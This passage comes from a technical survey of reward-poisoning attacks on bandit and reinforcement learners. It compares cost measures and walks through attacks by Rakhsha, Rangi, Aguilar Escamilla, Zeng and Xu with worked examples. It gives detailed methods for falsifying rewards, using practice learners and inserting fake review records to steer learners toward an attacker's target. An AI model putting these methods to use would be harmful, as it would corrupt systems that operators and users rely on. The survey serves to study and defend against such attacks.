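Squaring gives large changes more weight, so the attack with the lowest total spreads the shift a little. In the lever task, the squared changes total 121 if the attacker cuts the better lever's rewards by 1.1, and 3,025 if the attacker splits the shift evenly between the levers. The lowest total, about 119.8, comes from cutting the better lever's rewards by 1.089 and raising the worse lever's by 0.011. This would alter all 10,000 rewards to lower the total by about 1% compared with changing only the better lever's.

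The framework can include a per-step cap by restricting the numbers the attacker may add. But Zhu assumes the attacker can observe the learner completely, and doesn't prove how fast the total grows. He also warns that formulating an attack as a control problem doesn't by itself provide an efficient way to solve it.

### Learners in tasks with several states

An attacker in a task with several states has to consider where each action leads as well as what it pays. Rakhsha and colleagues took this step in 2020, using two measures:

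- average mismatch, the share of steps on which the learner's action differs from the target policy;
- average cost, which for summed changes is the running total divided by the number of steps.

They treat mismatch as the attacker's goal and report it separately from cost. In the lever task, mismatch averages 1% and the cost of the cut averages 0.011.

As in the planning version, the attacker knows the environment but not the learner's algorithm, and constructs a falsified environment in which the target policy outperforms every other policy by a margin ε. The learner receives its rewards from this environment during training. A learner with low regret will soon follow the target policy almost all the time.

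Low mismatch alone doesn't guarantee a low running total. If the falsified environment changes the reward for even one target action, the total grows every time the learner takes that action. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore require the attacker to leave the rewards and transitions of all target actions unchanged. This restriction also simplifies the calculation by splitting it into a separate problem for each unwanted action in each state. For a chain of 100 states, the calculation took about 1.3 seconds with the restriction and 273 seconds without it.

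To see how a regret bound limits the running total, consider a policy that differs from the target in one state. In the falsified environment, its average reward is at least ε lower. If it spends a share μ of its time in that state, it loses at least ε/μ on average each time it departs from the target. A learner that departs often must therefore have a high regret. Turning this around gives, in expectation,

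off-target steps ≤ (μ_max / ε) × (regret + 2V_max)

where μ_max is the largest such share for any unwanted action. V_max allows for the advantage of starting or finishing in a good state, and is the largest difference, positive or negative, between the value of a state under the target policy and what the policy earns on average. The attacker pays only on off-target steps, so

running total ≤ largest reward change × the bound on off-target steps

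The lever task has one state, so μ_max is 1 and V_max is 0. Each unwanted pull loses 0.1 under the false rewards, so 100 of them produce a regret of 10. The bounds are 10/0.1 = 100 off-target steps and a running total of 110, the same as before.

If the learner's regret grows as log T, so does the bound on the running total. If regret grows as √T, quadrupling the length of training doubles the bound on the total but halves the bound on the average per step. The same reasoning applies to learners that discount future rewards, for which Rakhsha and colleagues use a bound on the number of suboptimal steps instead of regret.

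In the two-state task from earlier sections, an attack's total depends heavily on which reward it changes. Suppose each of 10,000 runs starts in X and ends with probability 0.1 after every step. Cutting the reward for staying in X by 0.3 makes the learner go to Y, and the cuts total 30 if the learner stays on 100 steps across all runs. Raising Y's reward by 0.32 has the same effect, but the learner collects that reward about nine times per run, so the total is nearly 29,000. An interested party who can only offer payments cannot avoid this larger total.

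Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attack on their four-state chain and on a nine-state navigation task. The attack could change transitions as well as rewards, so the results don't show the effect of reward poisoning alone. When the learner was UCRL, which has a regret guarantee, the average mismatch and average cost kept falling. When it was a Q-learner that explored on one step in 1,000 throughout training, both averages levelled off above zero, so both running totals kept growing in proportion to time.

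The running total for an attack without the restriction on target actions also grew in proportion to time. When Rakhsha and colleagues instead measured the one-off change to the environment, this attack needed a much smaller change than the restricted one, which reversed the ranking of the two attacks on the same tasks.

### Whether summed cost was new

In the conference version of their paper, Rakhsha and colleagues write that the cumulative cost of an attack on an online learner "has not been studied in literature". This is wrong if it covers all learners trained during an attack. In their 2018 bandit paper, Jun and colleagues had already defined an attack's cost as the sum of all reward changes, and Liu and Shroff did the same in 2019. Rakhsha and colleagues cite both papers in their introduction, and Xiaojin Zhu co-wrote both the 2018 paper and theirs.

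The statement is more plausible if it refers only to tasks with several states. It appears in a comparison with earlier attacks on reinforcement learners, which Rakhsha and colleagues discuss separately from attacks on bandits. The journal version also suggests this narrower meaning, because it adds that Zhang and colleagues attack a learner during training but do not use the sum of the changes as the cost.

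On that reading, Rakhsha and colleagues' contribution was to extend an existing measure and idea. Jun and colleagues had already shown that an attacker who knows each arm's average reward should lower the rewards of unwanted arms, leave the target's alone and let the learner's low regret limit the total change. Rakhsha and colleagues proved that this also works when actions affect later states.

### An attacker who must learn the environment

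The attacks on learners with several states still required knowledge of the environment. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who begins without knowing the environment's rewards and transitions or the learner's algorithm. This attacker faces many learners in turn and can sacrifice some of them to gather information. The learners could be personal assistants that each learn to serve a different user, or driving agents that learn similar tasks.

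There are L learners, each of which trains for T steps. The attacker sees their states, actions and true rewards, but not their internal calculations. Its cost is the average over all L × T steps of

size of the reward change + λ if the action is off-target

This resembles Zhu's charge without the square. The penalty λ combines the attacker's effort and its failure in one number, so an attacker who does nothing still incurs a charge. In the lever task, doing nothing leaves about 9,900 unwanted pulls, for a charge of 9,900λ, while the charge for the cut is 110 + 100λ. Attacking is worthwhile only if λ is more than about 0.011.

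#### The attack when the environment is known

Rakhsha and colleagues start from the best attack they know of for an attacker who knows the environment. It cuts only the rewards for unwanted actions, each by the amount χ from their work on planning agents. For action a in state s, this can be written as

Q(s, a) − V(s) + ε/μ(s, a)

or zero if this is negative. Q and V are values under the target policy with the true rewards, and μ(s, a) is the neighbouring policy's share of time in s.

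Because the target actions' rewards are fixed, the cut needed for one action doesn't depend on the cuts made to others. So the same set of cuts is best whether the attacker minimises the largest change in the reward table or the sum of the changes. In the earlier studies that let the attacker alter the target actions' rewards too, the best edit depended on how the change was measured.

#### What replaces the missing knowledge

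The attacker gets the missing information from the first learners in the sequence. It replaces all their rewards with fair coin flips, 1 or 0, regardless of what they do, so every action is equally good on average. A learner with a performance guarantee must still try every action in every state many times. If it tried an action only a few times, it couldn't tell this environment from a nearly identical one in which that action was slightly better, and it would perform badly in that second environment, where the guarantee must also hold.

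Rakhsha and colleagues used this argument to derive a lower bound on how often each learner tries each action. A learner with a more precise guarantee collects more data for the attacker. The attacker doesn't need to know the learner's algorithm, because the bound follows from the guarantee alone.

The attacker uses its observations to build a set of plausible environments that contains the true one with high probability. It then calculates reward cuts that would work in all of them. For each unwanted action, it assumes the highest plausible Q-value, the lowest plausible value of following the target, and the smallest plausible share of time in the state. Uncertainty therefore makes the cuts larger than necessary. The attacker keeps gathering data until it can guarantee that no cut exceeds the necessary size by more than a chosen amount m, and then applies the cuts to all remaining learners.

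With high probability, the average cost is at most about

(practice learners / L) × cost per practice step + (largest ideal cut + λ + m) × share of off-target steps

The number of practice learners grows only as log L, so their share of the cost shrinks as the attacker faces more learners. The share of off-target steps among the remaining learners shrinks as training gets longer. Apart from m, the remaining learners' part of the bound is the same as for an attacker who knew the environment from the start.

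Suppose 1,000 learners make 10,000 pulls each in the lever task, and λ is 1. An attacker who knows the task accumulates 110 in reward changes and 100 in penalties per learner, an average of 0.021 per pull. Suppose an attacker without this knowledge needs 10 practice learners. Each adds about 10,000 to the total, because coin flips change the reward by 0.5 on average and half the pulls are off-target. With a cut of 1.2 for the other 990 learners, the average across all learners is about 0.032 per pull. With 10,000 learners, 15 of them for practice, the average would be about 0.023. With only 10 learners, all of them would be used for practice and the attack would never begin.

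#### What the attacker still has to know

Rakhsha and colleagues describe their attacker as having no knowledge of the environment, in the sense that it has to estimate what rewards actions bring and which states they lead to. The attacker still needs to know the lists of states and actions, the discount factor, the probabilities of the starting states and the scale of the random variation in rewards. It also has to see every step and be able to replace every reward.

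The theorem also requires that every policy have some chance of reaching every state, and that the learners usually find a policy whose expected reward is within α of the best. Here α must be less than about 0.35 times the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state. If some policy spends only 1% of its time in some state, α must be below about 0.0035. A learner that explores a large environment poorly may not meet this condition, and would also be a poor source of data for the attacker.

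The amount of practice required may be the greatest obstacle. In the lever task with a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards whose random variation has a scale of 1, the stopping rule requires more than a billion observations of each lever when there are 1,000 learners, m is 0.1 and the failure probability p is 0.05. The 1,000 learners would make only ten million pulls in total. The rule is cautious because it must cover every environment that meets the assumptions. A less cautious attacker might succeed with far less data, but would not have this guarantee.

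An attacker who already has records of other learners' behaviour could skip the practice phase, and Rakhsha and colleagues give a cost bound for that case too. They also suggest that a better attack might mix learning and attacking more gradually. Liu and Shroff's attacker does this in bandits. It has only one learner, which it can begin to mislead while still estimating the gaps. With several states, the attacker also has to estimate where unwanted actions lead and what the later states are worth.

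### Comparing the measures of cost

The main studies so far make the following assumptions. "Left free" means something can vary without changing the stated cost, although a study may limit or report it separately.

| Study | What is changed | What the attacker knows | What is charged | What is left free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Parkes, policy teaching | Payments attached to states | The environment, and either the agent's rewards or its responses to offers | Expected discounted payments | The number of rounds of trial offers |
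| Ma and colleagues, contextual bandits | Stored rewards | The stored data and the learning method | Edit size | How long the learner acts on the false data |
| Ma and colleagues, batch learners | Stored rewards | The dataset and the learning method | Edit size, by several measures of distance | How long the learner acts on the false data |
| Huang and Zhu | Cost signals, with a fixed false value for each state and action | The environment | Largest single change | How often the attacker repeats a change |
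| Rakhsha and colleagues, planning agents | Rewards, transitions or both | The environment, but not the algorithm | Distance between the true and false environments | How often the agent collects an altered reward |
| Zhang and colleagues | Each reward, up to a cap | The environment and the learner's Q-table | Off-target steps | The sum of the changes |
| Jun and colleagues | Each reward, without a cap | The algorithm and the scale of random variation | Running total | Size of single changes; off-target pulls |
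| Liu and Shroff, attacks during training | Each reward, without a cap | The scale of random variation | Running total | Size of single changes; off-target pulls |
| Zhu | Each reward, with or without a cap | The learner's full condition and method | Squared changes plus a penalty for off-target pulls | The cost of observing the learner |
| Rakhsha and colleagues, learning agents | Rewards and transitions during training | The environment, but not the algorithm | Average of summed changes | Off-target steps, reported separately |
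| Rakhsha and colleagues, unknown environment | Each reward, without a cap | States, actions, discount factor, starting probabilities and scale of random variation | Average of changes plus a penalty for off-target steps | Size of single changes; the cost of observing learners |

These studies measure cost in different units, so the same attack on the same learner can be described by six different numbers. Cutting the better lever's reward by 1.1 gives an edit size of 1.1 in the reward table, 100 off-target steps, a running total of 110 and an average cost of 0.011. Its cost is 221 by Zhu's measure if λ is 1, and its average cost is 0.021 by the 2021 study's measure.

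Often there isn't enough information to convert one measure into another. For example, the running total of Zhang and colleagues' Fast Adaptive Attack can't be worked out from its 30.4 off-target steps. With a cap of 1 per step, the total over 100,000 steps could be anything up to 100,000.

An attack's running total also depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten and the attacker multiplies every change by ten, the learner faces the same choices and can take the same number of off-target steps. But the running total is ten times as large, and the sum of squared changes is a hundred times as large. In a study that adds a penalty λ, the balance between effort and failure also shifts unless λ changes with the rewards.

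Growth rates are easier to compare, because changing the units doesn't turn a logarithmic total into a linear one. But an attack whose total grows faster may still have a smaller total after 10,000 steps, so growth rates are of little use for comparing attacks on a training run of fixed length.

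## Theory of when a cheap attack is impossible

The attacks that change rewards least in total lower the rewards of actions the attacker doesn't want and leave the target action's rewards alone. To do this, the attacker sometimes has to report a reward lower than any the task can produce. That is impossible with many reward signals, because they have a fixed range and the learner can reject any number outside it. For example, a click counts as 1 and its absence as 0, and a star rating lies between 1 and 5.

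### Rewards that cannot fall below zero

In the two-lever task, the attacker wanted the learner to pull a lever with a reward of 0 instead of one with a reward of 1, and cut the better lever's reward by 1.1, to −0.1. If rewards cannot fall below 0, the largest possible cut only makes the levers look equal, so the attacker must also raise the worse lever's reward on almost every pull. With the same margin of 0.1 and the same 100 unwanted pulls out of 10,000, the changes to the rewards total 100 × 1 + 9,900 × 0.1 = 1,090, compared with 110 before.

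A smaller margin reduces the payments but leaves more unwanted pulls. Against UCB, where the number of unwanted pulls grows with the inverse square of the margin, a margin of 0.06 leaves about 280 of them and reduces the total to about 860. Over 10 million pulls, the best margin is about a tenth as large and the total is about 88,000, ignoring a logarithmic factor. This is 0.9% of the number of pulls, down from 8.6%. The total grows roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the number of pulls, which is slower than T but far faster than log T.

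The floor causes this problem only because the target lever's reward is so low. If that reward were 0.2, the attacker could cut the better lever's reward to 0.1 and leave the target's unchanged. The cuts would total 90.

### A task that reward changes cannot subvert

With several states, a floor on rewards can protect a task even if the reward for every target action is well above it. Rangi and colleagues proved this in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* using an example with two states, here called A and B. In each state the agent can stay or switch to the other. The reward for staying is 0.25 in A and 0.6 in B, and the reward for switching is 1 in either state. Each run lasts two steps, and rewards are not discounted. The attacker wants the agent always to stay and may change a reward only when the agent switches, as in Rakhsha and colleagues'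 attacks during training.

An agent that starts in A and stays twice receives 0.5. If it switches and then stays in B, the attacker can report 0 for the switch but can't change the 0.6 for staying in B, because staying is the target action there. Switching first is therefore worth at least 0.6, and no permitted attack can make the target policy look best. If rewards had no lower limit, the attacker could report −0.2 for the switch, which would reduce the apparent value of switching first to 0.4.

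The restriction on what the attacker may change is essential if every run starts in A. An agent that follows the target policy then never sees B, so an attacker without the restriction could lower the reward for staying in B to 0.2 and report 0 for every switch. Staying would look best in both states, and the attacker would change rewards only after the agent had deviated from the target policy. If half the runs start in B, the same attack also changes two rewards in each of those runs, even when the agent follows the target policy.

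An attacker who can replace the agent's actions but not its rewards does no better in this task. When the agent tries to switch from A, the attacker can let it switch or make it stay. If the agent then stays at the second step, its total reward is 1.6 or 0.5, respectively. The attacker can make switching tie with the target policy but can't make it look worse.

### Changing actions and rewards together

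Rangi and colleagues showed that an attacker who can change both actions and rewards can always succeed, provided that every target action has an average reward above 0. Whenever the agent departs from the target policy, the attacker carries out the target action instead and reports a reward of 0. The agent then moves wherever the target action leads. In the example, an agent that tries to switch from A and then stays receives 0 + 0.25 instead of 0.5.

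The attacker doesn't need to know the rewards, the transitions or the learner's algorithm. Each departure from the target actions adds at least the lowest average reward of any target action to the learner's regret. That reward is 0.25 here, so a learner with a regret of 100 can depart at most 400 times. If staying in A gave a reward of only 0.01, the limit would be 10,000. The bound on the attack's cost therefore grows without limit as the target's rewards approach the floor.

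The cost in this theorem is the number of replaced actions plus the sum of all reward changes. If T is now the number of runs, this cost grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, against any learner whose regret grows as √T without an attack. No attack can improve on this rate against all such learners. Rangi and colleagues cite BARBAR-RL, an existing algorithm whose regret is of order √T + C² when an attacker makes changes totalling C. If C grows more slowly than √T, the regret still grows more slowly than T, and the attack fails.

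For unbounded rewards, they designed an attack that changes only rewards and also has a cost of order √T. The attacker does not initially know the average rewards or the transitions, but it knows the scale of random variation and a range that contains all the averages. It estimates the average rewards during training but never learns the transitions. Instead, it assumes that an unwanted action leads to the best possible rewards and the target action to the worst, and sets the false reward low enough to outweigh the difference. Even with perfect estimates, it would report slightly less than −0.5 for switching from A at the first step, although anything below −0.1 would be enough.

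With this excess, the attacker does not need the practice learners that Rakhsha and colleagues' attack on unknown environments requires. But the false rewards drift as the estimates improve, as they do in Liu and Shroff's attack on bandits, so the learner's regret guarantee has to hold for drifting rewards.

### A test for linear tasks

One example proves that resistant tasks exist, but recognising others requires a test. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues found such a test for linear tasks. In a linear task, d numbers called features describe each combination of state and action. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the probabilities of the next states are also linear in them. A learner that knows the features can apply what it learns about one action to others it has rarely tried. An ordinary reward table is the special case in which every combination has its own feature.

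They call a task attackable for a given target policy if, for every no-regret learner, some attack makes the learner follow that policy in all but a vanishing share of runs, with a running total that grows more slowly than the number of runs. To find out whether a task is attackable, one looks for false reward weights that

maximise ε

subject to three conditions:

- in every state that the target policy visits, the target action's Q-value exceeds every other action's by at least ε;
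- in those states, the target action pays its true reward;
- at each step of a run, the weights have a length (the square root of the sum of their squares) of at most √d.

The theorem is that the task is attackable if and only if the largest possible ε, written ε*, is positive. The condition on Q-values gives the learner a reason to follow the target policy. The condition on the target's rewards ensures that the attacker changes no rewards while the learner follows that policy, and the limit on the weights bounds each change the attacker makes when the learner deviates. Once the target policy is fixed, Q-values are linear in the reward weights, so finding ε* is a convex program that standard software can solve.

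A small example shows how features can block an attack. A service repeatedly recommends one of three films, and its learner describes each film by two features, drama content and comedy content. The drama has features (1, 0), the comedy has (0, 1), and a film that weakly mixes the two has (0.4, 0.4). The true weights are 0.8 for drama and 0.4 for comedy, so the rewards are 0.8 for the drama, 0.4 for the comedy and 0.48 for the mixed film. The attacker wants the service to recommend the mixed film.

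The mixed film's reward is 0.4 times the sum of the two weights. For that reward to stay at 0.48, the weights must add up to 1.2, so at least one of them must be 0.6 or more. The drama or the comedy will therefore always appear to have a reward of at least 0.6, so ε* is 0.48 − 0.6 = −0.12. Dropping the requirement that the target's reward stay the same hardly helps. If the weights have a positive sum, the better of the other two films gets at least half of it and the mixed film gets only 0.4 of it. The mixed film could therefore come out ahead only if its own reward were negative.

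If the mixed film had features (0.6, 0.6) instead, its reward would be 0.72 and ε* would be 0.12. The attacker would report 0.6 for both of the other films, lowering the drama's reward by 0.2 and raising the comedy's by 0.2. The attacker would raise the comedy's reward, even though it doesn't want the learner to choose that film, to keep the false rewards consistent with what the learner sees from the mixed film.

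An attacker may also accept any of several actions in each state. The program can handle this if all the acceptable policies visit the same states. Otherwise, a learner drawn towards one acceptable policy may end up in a state where the attack on that policy fails, so the attacker has to test the policies one by one.

### The proof in both directions

If ε* is positive, the attacker uses the weights the program finds. The attacker reports the false reward whenever the learner departs from the target policy and the true reward otherwise. The learner therefore faces a fixed task in which the target policy is best. The learner's low regret then limits the running total, as in Rakhsha and colleagues' attack on learners with reward tables.

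To show that a negative ε* rules out a cheap attack, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues needed a no-regret learner that resists one. They chose LSVI-UCB, a relative of UCB that fits weights to all the rewards it has seen. If a cheap attack succeeded against it, the learner would follow the target policy in nearly every run, so its data on the target's actions would grow in proportion to training time. The attacker's total change to the rewards would grow more slowly, so its effect on the average would vanish, and the learner would estimate the target's Q-values almost correctly.

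When the learner follows the target policy, its estimates for the target actions are at least as high as those for the alternatives. The proof converts these estimates into reward weights that leave the target's rewards unchanged and satisfy the other conditions with an ε of at least 0. If ε* is negative, no such weights exist, so the attack cannot have succeeded.

The proof uses a modified version of LSVI-UCB, although the paper's main text calls it "vanilla". The standard version has a constant, normally 1, that pulls the fitted weights towards zero. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues replace it with 4HS√(dt), where H is the length of a run, S the number of states, d the number of features and t the number of runs so far, to keep the fitted weights within the limit on length. With two states, two steps and four features, the constant would be 3,200 after 10,000 runs. They state that the modified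 learner is still no-regret, which is all the theorem needs, but the theorem doesn't establish that the standard version resists attack.

### Earlier results as special cases

In 2022, Wang, Xu and Wang characterised which linear bandits resist cheap attacks. Balasubramanian and colleagues did the same in 2024 for combinatorial bandits, where the learner picks a set of arms at once. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues recover the linear bandit result by setting the run length to one step.

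They also report that their test gives ε* = −0.1 for the example by Rangi and colleagues. This is the gap between 0.5 and 0.6, assuming that runs can start in either state and that rewards cannot fall below 0. The limit on the weights doesn't prevent negative rewards. With four features, it would allow a reward of −0.2 for switching from A, which would make ε* positive.

With a per-step cap Δ instead of the limit on the weights, they obtain ε* = 2(Δ − Δ₃)/(1 + γ), where Δ₃ is the cap above which Zhang and colleagues guarantee a fixed attack. This can only be a lower bound on ε*, because an attack can also work under a smaller cap. In the earlier two-state task, Δ₃ is 2.66, but cutting the reward for staying by 0.3 is enough to make going look better without changing the target's rewards.

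### An attacker who does not know the task

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also designed an attack for someone who knows the features but not the rewards or transitions. All false rewards must lie between 0 and 1. The attack has two stages:

1. For the first T₁ runs, the attacker replaces the rewards with artificial ones that favour the target policy, and refines them as it learns where actions lead. Once the learner mostly follows the target policy, the attacker collects the true rewards, which it sees before replacing them.
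2. The attacker uses these records to estimate how much worse each unwanted action has to look. It then penalises only unwanted actions, apart from temporary corrections to the target's rewards that compensate for the false history from the first stage.

The running total is at most of order

HT₁ + d^(3/2) H^(5/2) S × (√(T × T₁) + T/√T₁)

apart from logarithmic factors. A longer first stage gives better estimates but leaves more false history to overcome. Making T₁ proportional to √T balances the two, and the total then grows as T^(3/4).

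That bound is useful only for very long training. With two states, two steps and four features, the factor in front of T^(3/4) is about 90. An attacker who changed every reward by the maximum of 1 would make a total change of 2T, and the bound falls below 2T only after about 4 million runs, even ignoring constants and logarithms.

The theorem also applies only to optimistic learners that build a model of the task. Every action must keep the agent within a set of states that the attacker chose in advance, and the records must be varied enough to estimate from. The theorem assumes that both stages find a sufficient margin, that suitable corrections exist, and that the learner recovers from the first stage at a given rate. If either stage finds no margin, the procedure returns "non-attackable", but Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that a different attack might still work.

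The proof appears to have a gap when a penalty pushes a reward below 0. It relies on the claim that forcing a penalised reward into the range from 0 to 1 can only lower it. But a penalised reward never exceeds 1, so forcing it into the range can only raise it, from a negative number to 0. The agent then receives a higher reward for the unwanted action than the attacker planned. In the example with states A and B, an attacker who needed to report −0.2 for switching would have to report 0, and the agent would still prefer to switch. The argument works if the penalties never push a reward below 0.

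### Experiments on learned representations

Few realistic tasks are linear in features known beforehand. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore used CTRL, a method that trains neural networks to produce features in which a task is approximately linear. They applied it to three simulated control tasks: driving a car up a hill (Mountain-Car), making a two-legged robot run (Half-Cheetah) and balancing a pendulum. The attacker wanted the car to climb the opposite hill, the robot to run backwards and the pendulum to stay at 90 degrees. The researchers trained agents on modified rewards to obtain these target policies, then discarded the modified tasks.

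CTRL is randomized, so it learns different features each time, and the same task can have a positive ε* under one set and a negative one under another. For each task, the experiments used 100 representations that the test classed as attackable and 100 that it classed as robust. A learner using each representation was then attacked for up to 20,000 runs. The two measures of success were whether the growth of the running total slowed and whether the learner adopted the target behaviour.

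| Task | Attackable: growth slowed | Attackable: target behaviour adopted | Robust: growth did not slow | Robust: target behaviour not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain-Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test predicted most outcomes correctly and was more reliable when it predicted that an attack would succeed. In 7 to 12% of the cases it classed as robust, the attacker still achieved its goal, so a designer who relied on the test would have been wrong in those cases. These exceptions don't contradict the theorem, which concerns exactly linear tasks and unlimited training.

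The measures are imperfect. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues expected the total to grow faster than training time in robust cases, but it can't do so indefinitely if each change is bounded. In their plots, they measure the difference between two policies by comparing the weights of the neural networks, although networks with very different weights can behave alike.

### How far the robustness extends

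Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a task attackable if cheap attacks work against every no-regret learner, and intrinsically robust otherwise. They attribute this robustness to the geometry of the task, but a task counts as robust if even one no-regret learner resists cheap attacks. Other learners may still be easy to mislead.

In the film example, the combination of the task, the features and a learner that uses them protects the service. The linear learner resists the attack because it learns from thousands of true rewards for the mixed film that the two weights add up to 1.2. Ordinary UCB is also a no-regret learner for three films, but it ignores the features and keeps a separate average for each film. If an attacker reported 0.38 for the drama and the comedy, UCB would settle on the mixed film. If UCB tried the drama and the comedy 100 times each, the running total would be 100 ×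 0.42 + 100 × 0.02 = 44.

Robustness also depends on which behaviour the attacker wants. An attacker who wanted the comedy recommended could leave its reward at 0.4 and make the drama's reward appear lower than that, and no condition in the program prevents this. A designer would therefore have to run the test for every behaviour an attacker might want.

The proof is weakest when ε* is exactly 0. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues argue that such a task is not attackable, but they consider only attacks that leave the target's rewards unchanged. In the lever task, ε* is 0 if rewards must stay between 0 and 1, because an attacker who doesn't change the target's rewards can at best make the levers equal. But if the attacker raises the target's reward by a margin that shrinks as training gets longer, the total change grows more slowly than training time. This works against UCB and other learners.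 If a learner's regret is at most √T in every task, a margin of T^(−1/4) leaves at most T^(3/4) unwanted pulls and requires raising rewards by about T^(3/4) in total. The lever task therefore seems to be attackable, though the attacker must change rewards by much more in total than without the floor.

A total that grows in proportion to training time isn't necessarily large, either. In the example with states A and B, raising the reward for staying in A from 0.25 to 0.31 makes the target policy look best if the attacker also reports a reward of 0 for every switch. If half of 10,000 runs start in A, the increases add up to about 600, which an attacker might well be able to manage.

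The experiments don't support Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' conclusion that intrinsic robustness is "a strong safeguard against reward poisoning in applied RL systems", which they draw despite their caution about tasks that are only approximately linear. If the same control task can be attackable under one set of features and robust under another, robustness can't be a property of the task itself.

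### Promoting the target with fake records

Real manipulators often praise their own product instead of disparaging every competitor. In *Beyond Reward Suppression*, Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026) mention Amazon sellers who recruited reviewers through private Facebook groups and refunded their purchases in return for five-star reviews. They ask when a cheap attack on a bandit requires such promotion.

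The learner starts with a log of earlier choices and rewards, then continues to learn from genuine feedback. The attacker can add fake records to the log before the learner goes into service, but cannot interfere afterwards. Each fake reward must be within the valid range. The cost is the number of fake records, whatever rewards they contain, because a one-star review takes as much effort to fake as a five-star one. The attacker knows the original log, the learner's algorithm and how long the learner will operate.

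Against UCB, the attacker adds records with the highest reward for the target arm and records with the lowest reward for its rivals. The target's records must keep its average a height ρ above the floor, even after up to T genuine rewards have diluted them. If the target really pays almost nothing, this takes about ρT/R records, where R is the width of the reward range. The rivals need enough records to shrink UCB's bonus for uncertainty below ρ, which takes about 9σ² log T/ρ² records each, where σ measures random variation. With K arms, the cost is therefore about

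ρT/R + 9σ²(K − 1) log T/ρ²

As ρ rises, promotion takes more records and suppression takes fewer. At the best ρ, promotion accounts for two-thirds of the records, and the total grows as T^(2/3) × (K log T)^(1/3). The lever task with a floor had nearly the same split, with about 580 used to raise the target and 280 to lower its rival.

With two arms, rewards of 0 or 1, σ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the attacker needs about 40,000 favourable records for the target arm and 20,000 unfavourable ones for the other arm. If the attacker knew that the target arm's mean reward was at least 0.3, one favourable record and roughly 350 unfavourable ones would be enough.

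Zeng and colleagues also proved that no attack within their rules can do much better. When the target is very close to the floor, any attack with nearly the lowest possible cost must, with high probability, use about two-thirds of its records for promotion. This lower bound applies to UCB, though they also designed attacks for Thompson sampling, ε-greedy and a wider class of algorithms.

They tested the attack on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, counting four stars or more as 1 and lower ratings as 0. The target was *Glitter*, which had only 11 positive ratings out of 669, and its rivals were the most frequently rated films. UCB recommended *Glitter* in every round after deployment, in every repetition. When an attack limited to the same reward range only suppressed rivals, the learner still chose other films in nearly half of the one million rounds.

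Both the theory and the experiments assume a learner that treats every record as genuine and a small original log, with only five genuine records per film in the experiments. A larger log would make the averages harder to shift but would also reduce the learner's uncertainty about the rivals, so its overall effect on the attack's cost is unclear. The attacker must also add tens of thousands of records to a log that contains very few, and an operator who checked the log's size would probably notice.

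## Experiments on simulated control tasks and games

Most theorems about reward poisoning apply to learners that keep a table, average the rewards of a few arms, or use features in which a task is exactly linear. Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks instead, and its most popular algorithms have few guarantees that an attacker could exploit or a defender could rely on. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used simulations of deep reinforcement learners to check a theorem. Other experimenters study whether an attack works at all, how much performance the agent loses, and how little the attacker needs to know.

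### An attacker who knows neither the algorithm nor the environment

*Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) considers an attacker who sees each state, action and reward during training and can change the reward before it reaches the agent. The attacker knows which states and actions are possible, but not how actions change the state, how the environment sets rewards, or which algorithm the agent uses. The attacker also lacks the memory and computing power to learn these things during the attack.

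This attacker tries to make the best policy the agent learns perform as badly as possible, without steering the agent toward a particular policy. Xu and colleagues limit the number of steps at which the attacker may alter the reward, the size of each change and, in their experiments, the total change within an episode. If a change would break any of these limits, the attacker leaves the reward unchanged.

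Before training starts, the attacker picks an arbitrary policy. In one version of the attack, called action evasion, it penalises the agent for actions close to those in the policy, so the agent learns to avoid them. In the other, called action inducing, it penalises all other actions, so the agent learns to follow the policy. In a maze where only one turning leads to the exit, avoiding an arbitrary action at each junction may be enough to keep the agent inside. In an open room the agent can take another route, so action inducing does more damage by making it wander.

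Like the bandit attacks that need the least tampering, both versions penalise only actions that the agent will soon stop taking. Suppose a learner departs from the best available action on 1% of steps, and training fails to reach that standard 5% of the time. By Xu and colleagues' bound for tasks with a finite list of actions, the attacker then alters at most about 6% of steps on average. They assume that deep learners are this efficient, since nobody has proved it for the algorithms they attack. Consistent with that assumption, agents in their simulations of the hill-climbing task MountainCar rarely took the penalised actions after the early part of training.

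### Damage in eight tasks

Xu and colleagues tested the attacks on four tasks with a finite list of actions, such as balancing a pole, and on four simulated robots. For the first four tasks, they used two forms of deep Q-learning, which replaces the Q-table with a neural network. For the robots, they used four other common algorithms: DDPG, TD3, SAC and PPO. As a baseline, they tried an attack that adds a fixed amount to the reward at random moments.

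They scored each agent by its best test result during training, averaged over ten runs. This is a demanding standard for the attacker, because an agent that did well only briefly, or recovered after the attacker had used up its allowance, would still score highly.

The table gives the scores for Hopper, a one-legged robot that learns to move by hopping. Without an attack, the agents scored about 3,500.

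| Learner and attack | 0.1% of steps altered | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3, random moments | 3,580 | 3,524 | 3,482 | 3,021 |
| TD3, action evasion | 3,443 | 2,845 | 159 | 23 |
| TD3, action inducing | 3,452 | 3,072 | 963 | 1,501 |
| SAC, random moments | 3,468 | 3,414 | 3,355 | 3,492 |
| SAC, action evasion | 3,463 | 3,335 | 2,220 | 55 |
| SAC, action inducing | 3,397 | 3,489 | 2,224 | 2,901 |

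Altering 0.1% of steps had almost no effect. At 2%, action evasion left both learners barely able to move, while changes at random moments did little. Action inducing worked less well at 2% than at 1%, which is odd, since the attacker could have stopped early. Results varied greatly between runs. For SAC at 1%, Xu and colleagues report a spread of more than 1,100 points, which they label variance but which looks like a standard deviation. Some agents probably collapsed while others learned almost normally.

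The attacks usually worked on the other tasks too, but on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, they failed against one of the deep Q-learners. Action evasion hurt DDPG much more than action inducing did on the HalfCheetah robot, but the reverse was true for a deep Q-learner on MountainCar. An attacker who couldn't try both beforehand would have to guess which to use.

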